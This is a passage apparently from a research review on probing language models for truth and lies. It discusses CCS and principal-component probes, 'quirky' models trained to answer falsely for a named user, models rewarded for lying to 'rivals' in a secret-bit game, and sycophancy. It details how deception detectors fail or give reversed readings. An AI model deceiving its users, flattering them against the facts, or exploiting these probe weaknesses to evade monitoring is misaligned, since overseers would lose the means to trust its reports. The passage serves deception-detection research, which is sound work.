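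However, the researchers had to know which contexts were honest to get that result. Unsupervised probes are appealing because they should work without this knowledge, on everything the model is asked, regardless of whose name is in the prompt or how hard the question is. When Mallen and colleagues used CCS this way, the share of the gap it recovered fell from 54% to 15%, which leaves it closer to guessing than to the supervised probe. The principal-component probe's share fell less, by a third.

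The full data add hard questions as well as examples with Bob. If the model has low confidence in its answers to many of the hard questions, their activations may separate true from false less clearly, which could explain some of the drop in performance. The averages in the table don't distinguish this effect from Bob's. The distinction matters little to someone who wants to use the method, because the questions of interest are likely to be hard and may also be answered falsely.

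### Why more data could make a probe worse

One would naturally suspect that Bob's answers compete with the truth and win. A small calculation suggests that this is not enough. Suppose truth shifts the activations by 2 along one axis, and the prescribed answer shifts them by 1 along another. In Alice's contexts the two always agree, so the principal-component probe cannot tell them apart and picks a direction that mixes them in the ratio 2 to 1. When Bob's answer differs from the truth, this probe's score still favours the truth:

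2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3

Adding Bob's questions to the fitting data breaks the perfect agreement between the truth and the prescribed answer. The direction of greatest variance then turns towards the one that accounts for more variance, which is the truth, so the probe should improve. If the prescribed answer accounted for more variance, adding Bob's questions would make the probe worse. But in that case the probe fitted on Alice's questions would already have matched Bob's answers wherever they differed from the truth, which seldom happened with CCS.

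So something else in the mixed data probably attracts the probe. A likely candidate is the difference between "Yes" and "No", which the method is supposed to remove by centring. Suppose that, on an axis unrelated to truth, ending in "Yes" adds 10 and ending in "No" subtracts 10 when the prompt names Alice, but only 4 when it names Bob. With equal numbers of each, the means are +7 and −7. Subtracting them leaves:

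| Context | "Yes" half | "No" half | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | +3 | −3 | +6 |
| Bob | −3 | +3 | −6 |

If truth contributes a difference of only 2 in either direction, the principal-component probe will use the axis that separates Alice from Bob. CCS may use it too, because this axis gives the two halves of every pair opposite, confident scores, which is all its losses require. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proves a much more general version of this point. The resulting probe gives all of Bob's questions the same score, so its AUROC on them is 0.5. In a fit on Alice's questions alone, the means would be +10 and −10, and subtracting them would leave nothing along this axis.

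This is a conjecture about the quirky models, but it agrees with other findings about CCS. Schouten and Bloem showed that the datasets on which CCS is unreliable fail to isolate a single contrasting feature. A mixture of Alice and Bob would be such a dataset. Canavan and colleagues took two solutions to a mathematics problem and added an irrelevant feature to one of them, chosen at random. More prominent features reduced accuracy more. Most methods lost more than 10 points when the feature was a character's approval. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

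In the toy example, centring Alice's and Bob's questions separately would fix the problem. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* proposes a version of this that doesn't require knowing the groups in advance. The method sorts the contrast pairs into clusters and normalises each cluster separately. Canavan and colleagues tried it on some of their data and saw no reason to change their pessimistic conclusions.

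### A change of wording

The wording of the question matters more than the choice of contexts. In Mistral 7B, CCS recovered 67% of the gap when all the questions in a dataset followed one template. When Mallen and colleagues varied the template at random from question to question, it recovered −1%, which means that on average the probe was no better at finding the truth than one that had learned Bob's answers.

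Ending every prompt with the same standard question, while keeping the varied wordings, restored much of the lost performance. CCS then recovered 52%. The principal-component probe did as well when fitted on all the data as when fitted on Alice's easy questions. This is an important exception to the pattern in the table of averages, because it shows that fitting on a mixture of honest and misled contexts need not reduce performance.

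Leftover yes/no differences could explain both the failure and the repair. If one template ends in "True" or "False" and another in "Yes" or "No", a single pair of means cannot remove both differences. A shared ending makes the two differences more alike. It also puts the same words immediately before the token the probe reads. Words near that token have caused problems before. For example, a few words added after the answer disrupted CCS on GPT-J.

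CCS is sometimes more robust than the principal-component probe. On a set of statements about cities, Schouten and Bloem found that both methods were 99% accurate at the answer token in Llama 2. At the full stop that followed, CCS was still 98% accurate, but the principal-component probe fell to 51%. Either method can fail completely after a change that seems trivial to a reader, and someone without labels would have no direct way to notice.

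A standard closing question is at least cheap, since one can add it to almost any text. Researchers have had less success in making the probe itself indifferent to wording. EleutherAI, the research group where much of the work on quirky models took place, describes an attempt that starts from the principal-component probe. If a and b are the scores of the two halves of a contrast pair, that probe maximises

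Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(a, b)

The variance terms reward widely spread scores. The covariance term rewards opposite scores for a statement and its negation, so the simple method includes a form of the consistency that CCS explicitly optimises for. The team weighted these terms separately and added two more. One penalised different scores for paraphrases of the same statement, and the other used truth labels where available.

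EleutherAI fitted the new probe on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones. With standard endings, and averaged over all layers, the new probe's best settings reached an AUROC of 0.648. The ordinary principal-component probe reached 0.611, and a simple supervised probe, which takes the direction from the average false statement to the average true one, reached 0.63. EleutherAI calls the project's empirical side "largely unsuccessful". The paraphrase term helped slightly at best, and the negation term was harmful across all layers. Variance helped, although the team had expected it to be useless because it has no logical connection with truth.

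Unsupervised probes look better in these figures than they did in the earlier comparison. Within honest contexts, the principal-component probe came within 0.02 of a method that used labels, though not the strongest supervised probe. The contrast pairs also put all these probes at a disadvantage that is hard to measure. The models learned their quirk by predicting an answer at the end of the prompt. The probes read activations one step later, at an answer already supplied, where fine-tuning never trained the models' behaviour.

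### The probes seldom side with Bob

If the concern is deception, a probe that fails at random is less dangerous than one that confidently repeats the model's false answer. Mallen and colleagues tested for the second failure on the questions where Alice and Bob disagree. CCS rarely switched to tracking Bob's answer. Its accuracy in honest contexts also predicted how well it transferred to Bob's contexts.

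This is the experiment's best evidence for the method. CCS often finds a poor direction, but users can detect this by testing the probe on Alice's questions, where the right answers are known, and discard it before relying on it. This check would not have worked if the probe's answers had reversed when the model answered falsely, as happened in chat models told to lie.

The choice of layer may explain part of the difference. Probes on the quirky models tracked the truth independently of the output mainly in the middle layers. Mallen and colleagues chose where to read with a rule that doesn't look at Bob's answers when the probe is fitted on Alice's. They took the earliest layer at which the probe achieved 95% of its best improvement over chance in the context where they fitted it. If the best AUROC at any layer was 0.90, for example, they would use the first layer to reach

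0.5 + 0.95 × (0.90 − 0.5) = 0.88

An early layer that already contains the answer is less likely to have been altered by whatever the model does to produce Bob's answer instead. The experiments with false few-shot examples suggested reading before the critical layer, and the rule gives a practical way to do that.

Checking a probe on honest contexts can reveal that it was poor to begin with, but not that the model has started to represent truth differently in the contexts where it answers falsely. That rarely happened in the quirky models. Only labels from another model's misled contexts could show whether it is equally rare there.

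### What remains of the advantage

Mallen and colleagues conclude that CCS and the principal-component probe do not benefit directly from being unsupervised. Both worked best on Alice's easy questions, for which people already have labels. Once people have identified a context in which the model answers honestly, they can use its answers there as labels without checking each one. There is then little reason to use an unsupervised probe that recovers 54% of the gap when a supervised probe recovers 75%.

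One argument for using unlabelled data from untrusted contexts is that a probe trained on labelled easy questions might learn something that holds only for easy questions, which unlabelled hard questions could correct. Canavan and colleagues fitted a probe to jointly minimise the CCS losses on unlabelled hard data and the errors on labelled easy data. This sometimes did better than either method alone, but not reliably. The argument is still reasonable in principle, and the results with standard endings give it some support, but the average results from the quirky models don't support it.

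### One name, small models and light training

Every false answer comes in a context that names Bob. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) showed how much this can matter for a related task, anomaly detection. Mallen and colleagues had also built an anomaly detector, which learns what activations look like in Alice's contexts and flags departures from them. It distinguished Bob's contexts from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. But a detector can do this by responding only to the change of name, without detecting that the model is answering falsely.

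Johnston and colleagues replaced the two names with 16 in Alice's role and 16 in Bob's, and tested on names that the detector had not seen. Detection became no easier on any dataset they compared except modular addition, and on many it became much harder. They did not test CCS. A truth probe can't benefit from the name as a detector can, because the name doesn't reveal which of Bob's statements are true. The single name could even have hurt CCS in the mixed data by giving it a prominent feature to find. With subtler cues, the fall from 54% to 15% might be smaller, or the false answers might depend on something that disturbs the probe more, but nobody appears to have tested this.

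In the rebuilt datasets, splitting questions by difficulty can also split them by answer. Among the population questions, the answer was "true" for every easy question in an untrusted set of Alice's and for none of her hard test questions. Fitting CCS on such easy questions would risk removing truth along with the yes/no difference, for the reason given in the first toy example.

Mistral 7B and the other quirky models are small by current standards, and detection might be easier or harder in larger ones. Johnston and colleagues found anomalies harder to detect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the less capable Mistral 7B. With the same detector, the average AUROC was 0.741 for Llama and 0.816 for Mistral. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and Llama had also learned the quirk less well. On three of the datasets, it still had not learned to treat Bob differently when the researchers stopped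 training.

The training was also light. Mallen and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights in place and learns a small correction to them, and compared it with fine-tuning all the weights. Johnston and colleagues' models often learned to answer correctly first and only later learned to answer differently for Bob. Adding a false rule late, while the ability to answer correctly stays intact, favours any probe that looks for the truth in the middle layers. Longer training under stronger pressure could alter those layers as well.

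Finally, Bob's errors served no goal of the models and deceived nobody. Some of the prompts ask "Does Bob think that Leiria has a population greater than 30,000?", and "No" is arguably the truthful reply. Johnston and colleagues tested whether a supervised probe trained to tell common misconceptions from correct statements would also separate Bob's contexts from Alice's. In Mistral 7B its average AUROC was 0.64. On addition, where the model raises the first digit of Bob's answer by one, the AUROC was 0.45, slightly worse than chance, so the probe did not identify these errors as misconceptions.

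## A model rewarded for deceiving, and why truth and the prescribed answer can be confused

The quirky models learned their errors from examples of wrong answers. A model that learns to deceive because training rewards deception is a harder case for a probe. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), Dylan Jayabahu trained several models this way and tested supervised probes on them. Interpreting the results requires an argument about what a probe can learn from honest contexts, which also applies to unsupervised probes.

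### One set of labels, two meanings

In an honest context, the prescribed answer is the true one, so labelling statements as true or false also labels them as prescribed or not prescribed. A probe fitted to these labels may have learned either property, and collecting more data from honest contexts cannot settle which. The two properties differ only in a misled context. If the prescribed answer there is always the opposite of the truth, a probe that learned truth stays accurate, while a probe that learned the prescribed answer gives reversed predictions, as many probes did in chat models told to lie.

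With labels, adding misled contexts to the fit settles the matter, because a prescribed-answer probe then gets the misled examples wrong. CCS has no labels, and its losses treat the two probes alike. Suppose that in some misled context "Yes" is the true answer to a question and "No" is the prescribed one:

| Probe | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the truth | 0.95 | 0.05 | (0.95 − 0.95)² = 0 | 0.05² = 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
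| Follows the prescribed answer | 0.05 | 0.95 | (0.05 − 0.05)² = 0 | 0.05² = 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

In honest contexts the two probes give identical outputs, so their losses are equal on any mixture of honest and misled contexts.

Resolving the sign ambiguity does not solve this problem, because choosing each probe's sign in an honest context makes both probes accurate there but leaves one of them reversed in misled contexts.

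Burns and colleagues proposed checking the sign by joining two statements from opposite groups with "and". This check could help in some cases. If the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the truth, it is "true" for this false conjunction. A probe that tracks the prescribed answer would put the conjunction in its "true" group, which would reveal that it isn't tracking the truth. But the check fails if the model plays a character whose false beliefs are consistent with each other, since that character would also reject the conjunction.

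### Any yes-or-no property will do

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues proved that the CCS losses are compatible with far more than these two properties. Take any property that divides the questions in two, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. Let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and let the probe output p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then

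consistency loss = (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = 0

confidence loss = (the smaller of h and 1 − h)² = 0

The probe has the lowest possible loss and says nothing about truth.

A second theorem applies to any probe. Replacing both probabilities with one minus their value, on any set of questions, changes the probe's answers to those questions but not its loss. To prove this, Farquhar and colleagues had to correct the confidence loss, which rewards probabilities near 0 but not near 1. The original confidence loss is 0.49 for the pair 0.9 and 0.7, but only 0.01 for the flipped pair 0.1 and 0.3. Their version squares the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.01 for both pairs.

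The theorems show that such probes exist, but they don't show that CCS will find them. A linear probe can use only what varies along some direction in the activations, and a model is unlikely to represent the number of letters that way. It is much more likely to represent the prescribed answer that way, because it has to compute that answer to respond as the context requires.

The researchers' experiments show that CCS does find other properties. They added a sentence to each film review saying that Alice, supposedly an expert, thought the review was positive or negative, and they chose her opinion at random. On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, CCS and the principal-component probe then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The researchers point out that the probes may only have detected whether the candidate answer repeated the word in Alice's opinion. A similar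 effect may explain why DeBERTa's probes failed when the prompt named the wrong answer.

Another experiment rules out simple repetition and is closer to a misled context. The prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic, correctly except when the topic was a company, and explained that she answers wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. It ended with a text that Alice had not yet sorted. Half of these final texts were about companies, and the researchers used the other half to set each probe's sign. Almost half of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, gave Alice's wrong answers for companies but were accurate on other topics. Keeping the probe with the lowest loss, as Burns and colleagues did, may not help, because probes that give Alice's answers can have the same loss as probes that give the correct ones.

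The principal-component probe stayed accurate on companies, as did all the unsupervised probes on an instruction-trained version of T5. The candidate answers were also written as "Alice says" followed by a choice, so a probe that predicted her wrong answer had arguably found the truth about what Alice says.

### A secret bit, an ally and a rival

Jayabahu's experiment is a small game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, for example "the access flag is currently set to 1". The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. Under the original rewards, the model gained 1 point for a true answer to an ally and lost 1 for a false one. It gained 1.5 points for a false answer to a rival and lost 2 for a true one.

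Each prompt gives a new code, such as L for 0 and K for 1, and the model replies with one letter instead of the digit. If it replied with the digit, a probe that seemed to follow the prescribed answer might only have detected which digit the model was about to write. Because the code changes with each prompt, the letter alone reveals neither the bit nor the prescribed answer.

For each model, Jayabahu collected 1,000 games and used 70% of them to train supervised probes for the secret bit at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. One kind of probe was trained only on the ally trials, about 350, and the other on all 700 ally and rival trials. Jayabahu then tested how well both kinds ranked about 150 new rival trials by the true bit. The table gives the AUROC at the last layer.

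| Model | How it came to deceive | False answers to rivals | Fitted on ally trials | Fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Reward, three runs | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reward, larger training steps and batches | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Reward, corrected points | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Instruction | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
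| Llama-3.1-8B | Reward, same answer to every rival | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B | Reward, same answer to every rival | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The 1.000 for Gemma shows that a linear probe could still read the truth from the model's activations. Taken alone, the 0.006 from the same activations might wrongly suggest that the model had learned to hide it.

### Why the two scores sum to one

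On ally trials, the labels for the truth and the prescribed answer are identical, so a probe fitted to predict one is the same as a probe fitted to predict the other. On rival trials the two labels are opposites, so if the probe ranks a pair of trials correctly for one label, it ranks that pair wrongly for the other.

For example, let two rival trials with bit 1 score 0.2 and 0.6, and two with bit 0 score 0.5 and 0.9. The bit-1 trial scores higher in one of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC for the truth is 0.25. The prescribed answer is 1 for the other two trials, which score higher in three of the four pairs, so its AUROC is 0.75. In general,

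AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

Gemma's truth score of 0.006 is therefore also a nearly perfect prescribed-answer score of 0.994. Neither score is more fundamental, and they sum to 1 whatever the model represents. This relation shows only that a score below 0.5 does not imply a loss of information.

The probe fitted on both kinds of trial cannot be a sign-reversed copy of the ally-fitted probe. It must score bit 1 high for allies, where the prescribed answer is 1, and for rivals, where the prescribed answer is 0. A linear probe cannot do this using only the prescribed answer and the user's role, because it gives the prescribed answer the same weight in every context, and a term for the role shifts all rival scores equally. The activations must therefore contain something else that marks the bit. At the last layer of four reward-trained models, the two probes' directions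 were a little under 60 degrees apart, whereas a reversed copy would be at 180 degrees.

The comparison is flawed, as Jayabahu acknowledges, because the better probe had twice as many examples as well as a new kind, and no run used equal numbers. More ally trials could not have separated the two labels, so the amount of data is unlikely to explain a change from 0.006 to 1.000, but how much it contributed is unknown.

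### Models whose readings did not reverse

In two reward-trained models, the ally-fitted probe still ranked most rival trials correctly, but neither model had learned to lie. Each told every rival the same value regardless of the bit, so about half of its answers to rivals were false by coincidence. The original scoring may have encouraged such failures, since a model that lied to everyone still averaged 0.25 points per game.

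The prescribed answer for rivals was still the opposite of the truth in these two models. What differed was the answer the model was about to give. One possible explanation is that the ally-fitted probe responds both to the truth and to the coming answer. Suppose a bit of 1 raises its score by 1, and a coming answer of 1 raises it by 2. The table shows how much higher a trial with bit 1 then scores than a trial with bit 0:

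| Behaviour | From the truth | From the coming answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells an ally the truth | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| Lies to a rival | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| Tells every rival the same value | +1 | 0 | +1 |

This explanation reproduces the pattern, but the experiment doesn't confirm it. One could test it by scoring the same probe against both the prescribed answer and the actual answer on trials where the model errs, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

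Behaviour alone does not predict every reading either. A Mistral model instructed to deceive lied to rivals every time, yet its reading was 0.970. It told allies the truth only 53% of the time, so it wasn't reliably distinguishing allies from rivals. Whenever a model told allies the truth at least 98% of the time and lied to rivals at least 99% of the time, the ally-fitted probe scored 0.056 or less at the last layer.

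Rewarding a model for deceiving does not seem to hide the truth any differently than instructing it to deceive. In eight comparisons on models other than Llama, where the rewarded and instructed versions both played the game perfectly, the reading was reversed (0.000) for both. On Llama, the reading reversed only after reward training (0.000, compared with at least 0.985 for the instructed model), but the instructed model also lied less reliably, which may explain the difference.

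The reversal is also confined to the later layers. In one Gemma run, the ally-fitted probe still worked up to layer 16, but its score fell to 0.354 at layer 26 and 0.000 at layer 29 of 42. Jayabahu also followed three Llama runs through training. A probe at the middle layer that did best on ally trials classified rival trials with at least 86% accuracy throughout, even after accuracy at the last layer had collapsed. In this game, using a middle layer would have kept a probe trained only on honest trials from reversing. Mallen and colleagues found much the same with their quirky models. However, the prompt in Jayabahu's game states the secret bit, and a middle layer might simply hold a copy of it.

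### When the model must work out the bit

To test whether the probes were reading a copy of the bit, Jayabahu removed the bit from the prompt. One prompt instead gives queue P 74 items and queue Q 21, and defines the bit as 1 if P holds fewer items than Q. Other prompts use "more than" or swap the quantities, so neither the numbers alone nor the wording of the rule alone determines the bit.

In a Gemma model instructed to deceive, the truth probe fitted on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24. When the prompt stated the bit, the probe reached 1.000 by layer 4. The delay suggests that the model computes the answer across its layers. By layer 8, separate probes perfectly identified which quantity was larger and which rule applied, but the truth probe was still at chance, so it wasn't making the comparison itself from those two facts. When fitted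 on two versions of the task and then frozen, the truth probe scored between 0.93 and 0.98 on two other versions from layer 28 onwards.

The ally-fitted probe scored poorly at every layer sampled in Gemma, between 0.374 and 0.551, so choosing a different one of those layers would not have produced a good score. In Qwen2.5-14B it fell to 0.285 at layer 40, where the probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000.

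This version is a weaker test of deception. The Gemma model gave rivals a false answer only 54.5% of the time and gave allies the right one 73.3% of the time. None of three attempts to train models by reward on this version produced a model that told allies the truth and lied to rivals. So the clearest result still comes from a model that had the answer in its prompt.

### Two probes that pass the same check

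The ambiguity can also make a model seem to have changed when only the probe has changed. Jayabahu tested 15 wordings of an instruction to deceive rivals on Llama-3.1-8B, in a simpler game where the model answered with the digit. Jayabahu fitted a probe on the ally trials of one wording and froze it. For each of the other 14 wordings, Jayabahu also fitted a new probe on that wording's own ally trials.

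The frozen probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on rival trials. The refitted probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on the same trials, which on its own would look as though some wordings reverse the model's representation of truth. The gap was largest with the strongest wording, which told the model to lie to rivals without exception. With that wording, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986.

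Nothing in the ally trials distinguished the good probe from the bad one, nor did the model's behaviour. Under another wording, the model lied to rivals almost as often (80.3% of the time, compared with 80.5%), but the refitted probe scored 0.998.

A frozen probe can also do worse than a refitted one. Jayabahu fitted probes on both ally and rival trials in the game with a stated bit, then applied them unchanged to the game where the model had to work the bit out. In the reward-trained Gemma model, the score fell as low as 0.282, while probes refitted on the new game reached 1.000. A direction that tracked truth for both allies and rivals in one game did not track it in the other, so even fitting on both kinds of trial had not found a general truth direction.

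### Readable, but perhaps not used

Jayabahu tested whether the model uses the information the probes detect by steering it, which means adding a multiple of each probe's direction to the activations to try to change the answers. In the reward-trained Gemma model, steering with the direction fitted on both kinds of trial made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful, even when the added vector was longer than a typical activation.

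In the instructed Gemma model, steering at layer 32 changed how often the model truthfully told rivals that the bit was 1. The rate ranged from 37% to 52% with the direction fitted on both kinds of trial, and from 16% to 93% with the ally-fitted direction. The direction fitted on both kinds tracked the truth better but affected behaviour less, which would make sense if the ally-fitted direction partly represents the coming answer. The test cannot confirm this explanation, because pushing every answer towards 1 also makes the model more truthful whenever the bit is 1.

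Removing a direction was no more informative, because a new probe could still read the bit perfectly from what remained after Jayabahu removed it. Unchanged behaviour would therefore not show that the model did not use the bit.

### Separating the labels in a larger model

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that the data used to fit a probe matter. It evaluated eight existing probes on Llama 3.3 70B, using questions where the true answer broke an instruction. One example is a prompt to compute 7 + 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The candidate answers are "(13)", which is true but has the wrong brackets, and "[11]", which is false but follows the instruction.

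A standard truth probe, fitted on labelled plain statements about cities and translations, had an AUROC of 0.070, meaning it almost always ranked a false answer in the right format above a true answer in the wrong format. Truth probes can therefore confuse truth with what the prompt calls for even when, as here, nobody has asked the model to lie.

The researchers then built a probe whose fitting data included questions where the prompt required the wrong answer, with labels that followed the facts. It scored 1.000, but they had chosen the data to remove the confusion between truth and the prescribed answer, so a harder test is more informative. The model played 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and each probe had to rank true answers above the character's false ones. When both answers came after the character's prompt, an earlier probe already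 adapted to chat scored 0.885 and the new one scored 0.976.

Separating the labels in one kind of context does not guarantee that they stay separate in others. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* describes a supervised probe that learned to track the facts on opposite day but still gave reversed readings on questions about chakras after a role-play on that subject. The model's own accuracy on those questions fell from 77.8% to 0%. In another role-play, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the readings swung back and forth with the side the model was taking.

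Von Klinski and colleagues found a similar gap on another model. A probe that adds the question "Did you lie?" after each answer did almost perfectly on their three tests for specific confusions, but scored 0.171 on the role-play answers. It must have been responding to something the tests did not cover.

### Without labels, mixing contexts may not help

Jayabahu tested no unsupervised probes. The argument about honest contexts applies to them unchanged, but the remedy does not, because it works through the labels. The toy example for the quirky models gave truth the larger shift. Suppose instead that truth shifts the activations by 1 along one axis and the prescribed answer shifts them by 2 along another. The table gives the score of a true statement in each context, where a negative score means the probe calls it false:

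| Probe | Fitted on | Honest context | Misled context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal-component | Honest contexts | 1×1 + 2×2 = 5 | 1×1 − 2×2 = −3 |
| Principal-component | Half honest, half misled | 2 | −2 |
| Supervised | Half honest, half misled | 1 | 1 |

The principal-component probe reverses in misled contexts, whether it combines the axes for truth and the prescribed answer or picks the larger one. The supervised probe finds the truth axis because it is trained with labels. Without labels, the outcome depends on which of the two properties is more prominent in the activations, and the user cannot check that.

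The quirky models show that CCS can find the truth rather than the prescribed answer, since its answers seldom matched Bob's. But mixing contexts did not help there either, and cut the share of the gap that CCS recovered from 54% to 15%. The experiment with Alice and the companies shows that CCS can also find the prescribed answer, at least for some random starts.

One method tested by von Klinski and colleagues is related to the principal-component probe. It finds the main direction along which the same true statements differ when given with an instruction to be honest and with an instruction to be untruthful. It uses no truth labels, but it does require a record of which instruction came with each text. It scored 0.824 on the role-play answers but 0.069 on the brackets test, no better than the standard supervised truth probe.

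### Unsupervised probes on harder data

Canavan and colleagues give the broadest recent evidence on CCS and the principal-component probe themselves. They used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, without chat training. Nothing in the experiments encouraged the models to deceive, but the results show what the probes pick up when they could also pick up features other than truth.

In the researchers' test of a character's approval on mathematics problems, a professor agreed with the correct solution half of the time, at random. A probe that followed the professor completely would be right 50% of the time. Most methods dropped by more than 10 points, which suggests that they partly followed the professor's opinion. The researchers had set the signs of the unsupervised probes to give the best score, so the choice of sign did not cause the drop.

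Changing the question did not reliably change which property the probes detected. When prompts asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, the predictions of CCS and the principal-component probe matched the comments' toxicity about as well as, or better than, their explicitness. Likewise, when a prompt asks for the truth, a probe may still track whatever property is most prominent.

Another experiment resembles monitoring a model that rarely misbehaves. The data were sequences of ten computer commands. Most sequences were safe, but some ended by downloading and launching a dummy malicious program. When at least 99% of the examples used for fitting were safe, no unsupervised method had an AUROC above 0.75 on a test set containing both safe and malicious sequences. A supervised probe fitted only on simple comparisons of numbers reached 0.87 in the larger model but 0.67 in the smaller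 one.

Truth and the prescribed answer are also harder to tell apart when misbehaviour is rare. If 1% of contexts are misled, the two agree on 99% of the fitting data, so an unsupervised probe finds almost the same mixture of them as it would from honest contexts alone.

In the last experiment, the researchers mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give the opinions middling scores and spread the solutions towards true and false. They measured what share of the overall spread came from the mathematics. A share of 50% means that the scores for the two kinds of text had the same distribution. None of the methods that worked without labels for the task reached 60%.

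CCS had largely separated the mathematics from the politics, much as the toy example with Alice and Bob suggested it might separate different kinds of context.

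## How close these tests come to a model that lies on purpose

A model's false answer is a lie only if four conditions hold. The model must be able to tell what is true. It must form a judgement about the question in the context where it answers, not only when asked in another way. Its answer must contradict that judgement. And it must give the answer in order to make someone believe something false.

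Burns and colleagues' method can work only if the first two conditions hold, since no probe can find a judgement that the model never makes. The other two concern what the model does with its judgement, and why. In principle, a truth probe should give the same reading whether a model is lying, acting or obeying an order. But a model that deceives for its own reasons may process a false statement differently from a model that obeys, so a probe could succeed on one and fail on the other.

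### The tests against the conditions

Researchers can fairly easily check that a model can tell the truth by asking it the same question in an honest context. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a study of deception detection, notes that earlier benchmarks often confuse deception with a lack of knowledge.

It is harder to check that the model judges what is true while it answers falsely, because asking again changes the context. If a supervised probe can read the truth from the activations in the misled context, the information is present there, though the model may not be using it. Accuracy far below chance is also evidence, because a model that gets only 4% of true-or-false questions right must be able to distinguish true from false, unless it has memorized particular wrong answers.

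| Test | Can the model tell the truth? | Does it judge the matter in the misled context? | Does it answer otherwise? | To create a false belief? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absurd prefix (UnifiedQA) | Mostly: 80% right without the prefix | Probably: probes on the encoder stayed accurate | On some questions: accuracy fell to 71% | No |
| False examples (GPT-J) | Often: 65.5% right after true examples | Partly: cutting the late layers restored some accuracy | Often, unless the labels had changed meaning | No |
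| Order to lie (LLaMA-2-70b-chat) | Yes: 96% right when told to be honest | Probably: some frozen probes still worked in early and middle layers | Almost always | It follows an order |
| Trained character (quirky models) | Yes, except on some hard questions | Yes: a supervised probe fitted in Alice's contexts recovered 89% of the gap | Where Bob's rule gives a different answer | No: it applies a rule |
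| Rewarded deception (Gemma-2-9B) | Yes: the prompt states the answer | The truth stays readable, perhaps as a copy | Always, to rivals | Unknown |

All five tests fall short in the last column. The rewarded models come closest, because they earned points for giving rivals false answers. But no rival formed a belief, and the points depended only on the answer, so a model could earn full points without representing what a rival might believe.

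Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, adapt a scale of deception from the study of animals. A stick insect deceives passively, through the shape of its body. An opossum that plays dead responds to a threat, but by instinct. A poker player bluffs to change what an opponent believes, and would play differently if the opponent believed something else. Smith and colleagues call the poker player's kind complex deception and regard it as the most important kind for a deception detector to catch. They count a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users with a certain name as conditioned behaviour, like the opossum's, and the quirky models fit that description well.

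Researchers can distinguish complex deception from a conditioned response by changing what the target believes and checking whether the model's behaviour changes too. In the game with allies and rivals, the prompt could state that the rival always assumes the opposite of what it hears. A model that aimed to mislead the rival would then tell it the truth, while a model that had only learned to give rivals the wrong letter would keep doing so.

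### Does a model have beliefs to contradict?

The conditions assume that a model has something like beliefs. In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann reject the argument that a system trained only to predict words cannot have beliefs. They argue that keeping track of the truth might help it predict, and that whether a model has beliefs is an empirical question.

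Levinstein and Herrmann are pessimistic about the probes. They tested CCS and supervised probes on LLaMA 30B, and the probes failed to generalise in basic ways. Supervised probes, for instance, misjudged the negations of statements like those used to fit them. Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that neither truth labels nor a consistency rule singles out what the model believes, because a property such as being commonly believed fits both almost equally well. This conceptual objection would stand even if the probes had done better.

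The difference between what a model takes to be true and what its listener will find believable matters most when the model lies. Such a model might represent both, and a good lie is believable even though the model takes it to be false.

Smith and colleagues take the more practical view that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps predict what the system does. This often works for animals, because we know roughly what they want and can infer what they believe from their actions. We are unsure what a language model wants, if anything. It also only produces text in an ordinary conversation, so when two of its statements conflict, we have no separate action to show which one it believes.

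### Agreeing with the user

A chat model may replace a correct answer with a false one because the user prefers it, even when nobody has told the model to lie. Ying and colleagues tested whether supervised truth probes detect this behavior, called sycophancy.

They first fitted probes to true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethical judgements. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe fitted to any one kind worked well on the other four. On sycophantic answers, the same probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55.

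Ying and colleagues collected these answers by first asking the model science and mathematics questions without any context. Then they asked again, adding a description of the user, such as "a physics professor at Stanford", and the answer the user favoured. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie. For comparison, they kept the question and biography the same but had the user favour the model's original choice. The model gave sycophantic answers 8.5% of the time.

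The low score could mean that the probes missed a lie or that the professor persuaded the model. In both halves of each comparison, the model ends up agreeing with the user. If it sincerely accepted the user's answer each time, a working truth probe would rate both answers as true and score about 0.5. The model's behaviour is compatible with sincere acceptance, since it switched more often when it was less confident and when its original answer was wrong, as a sensible person deferring to an expert might.

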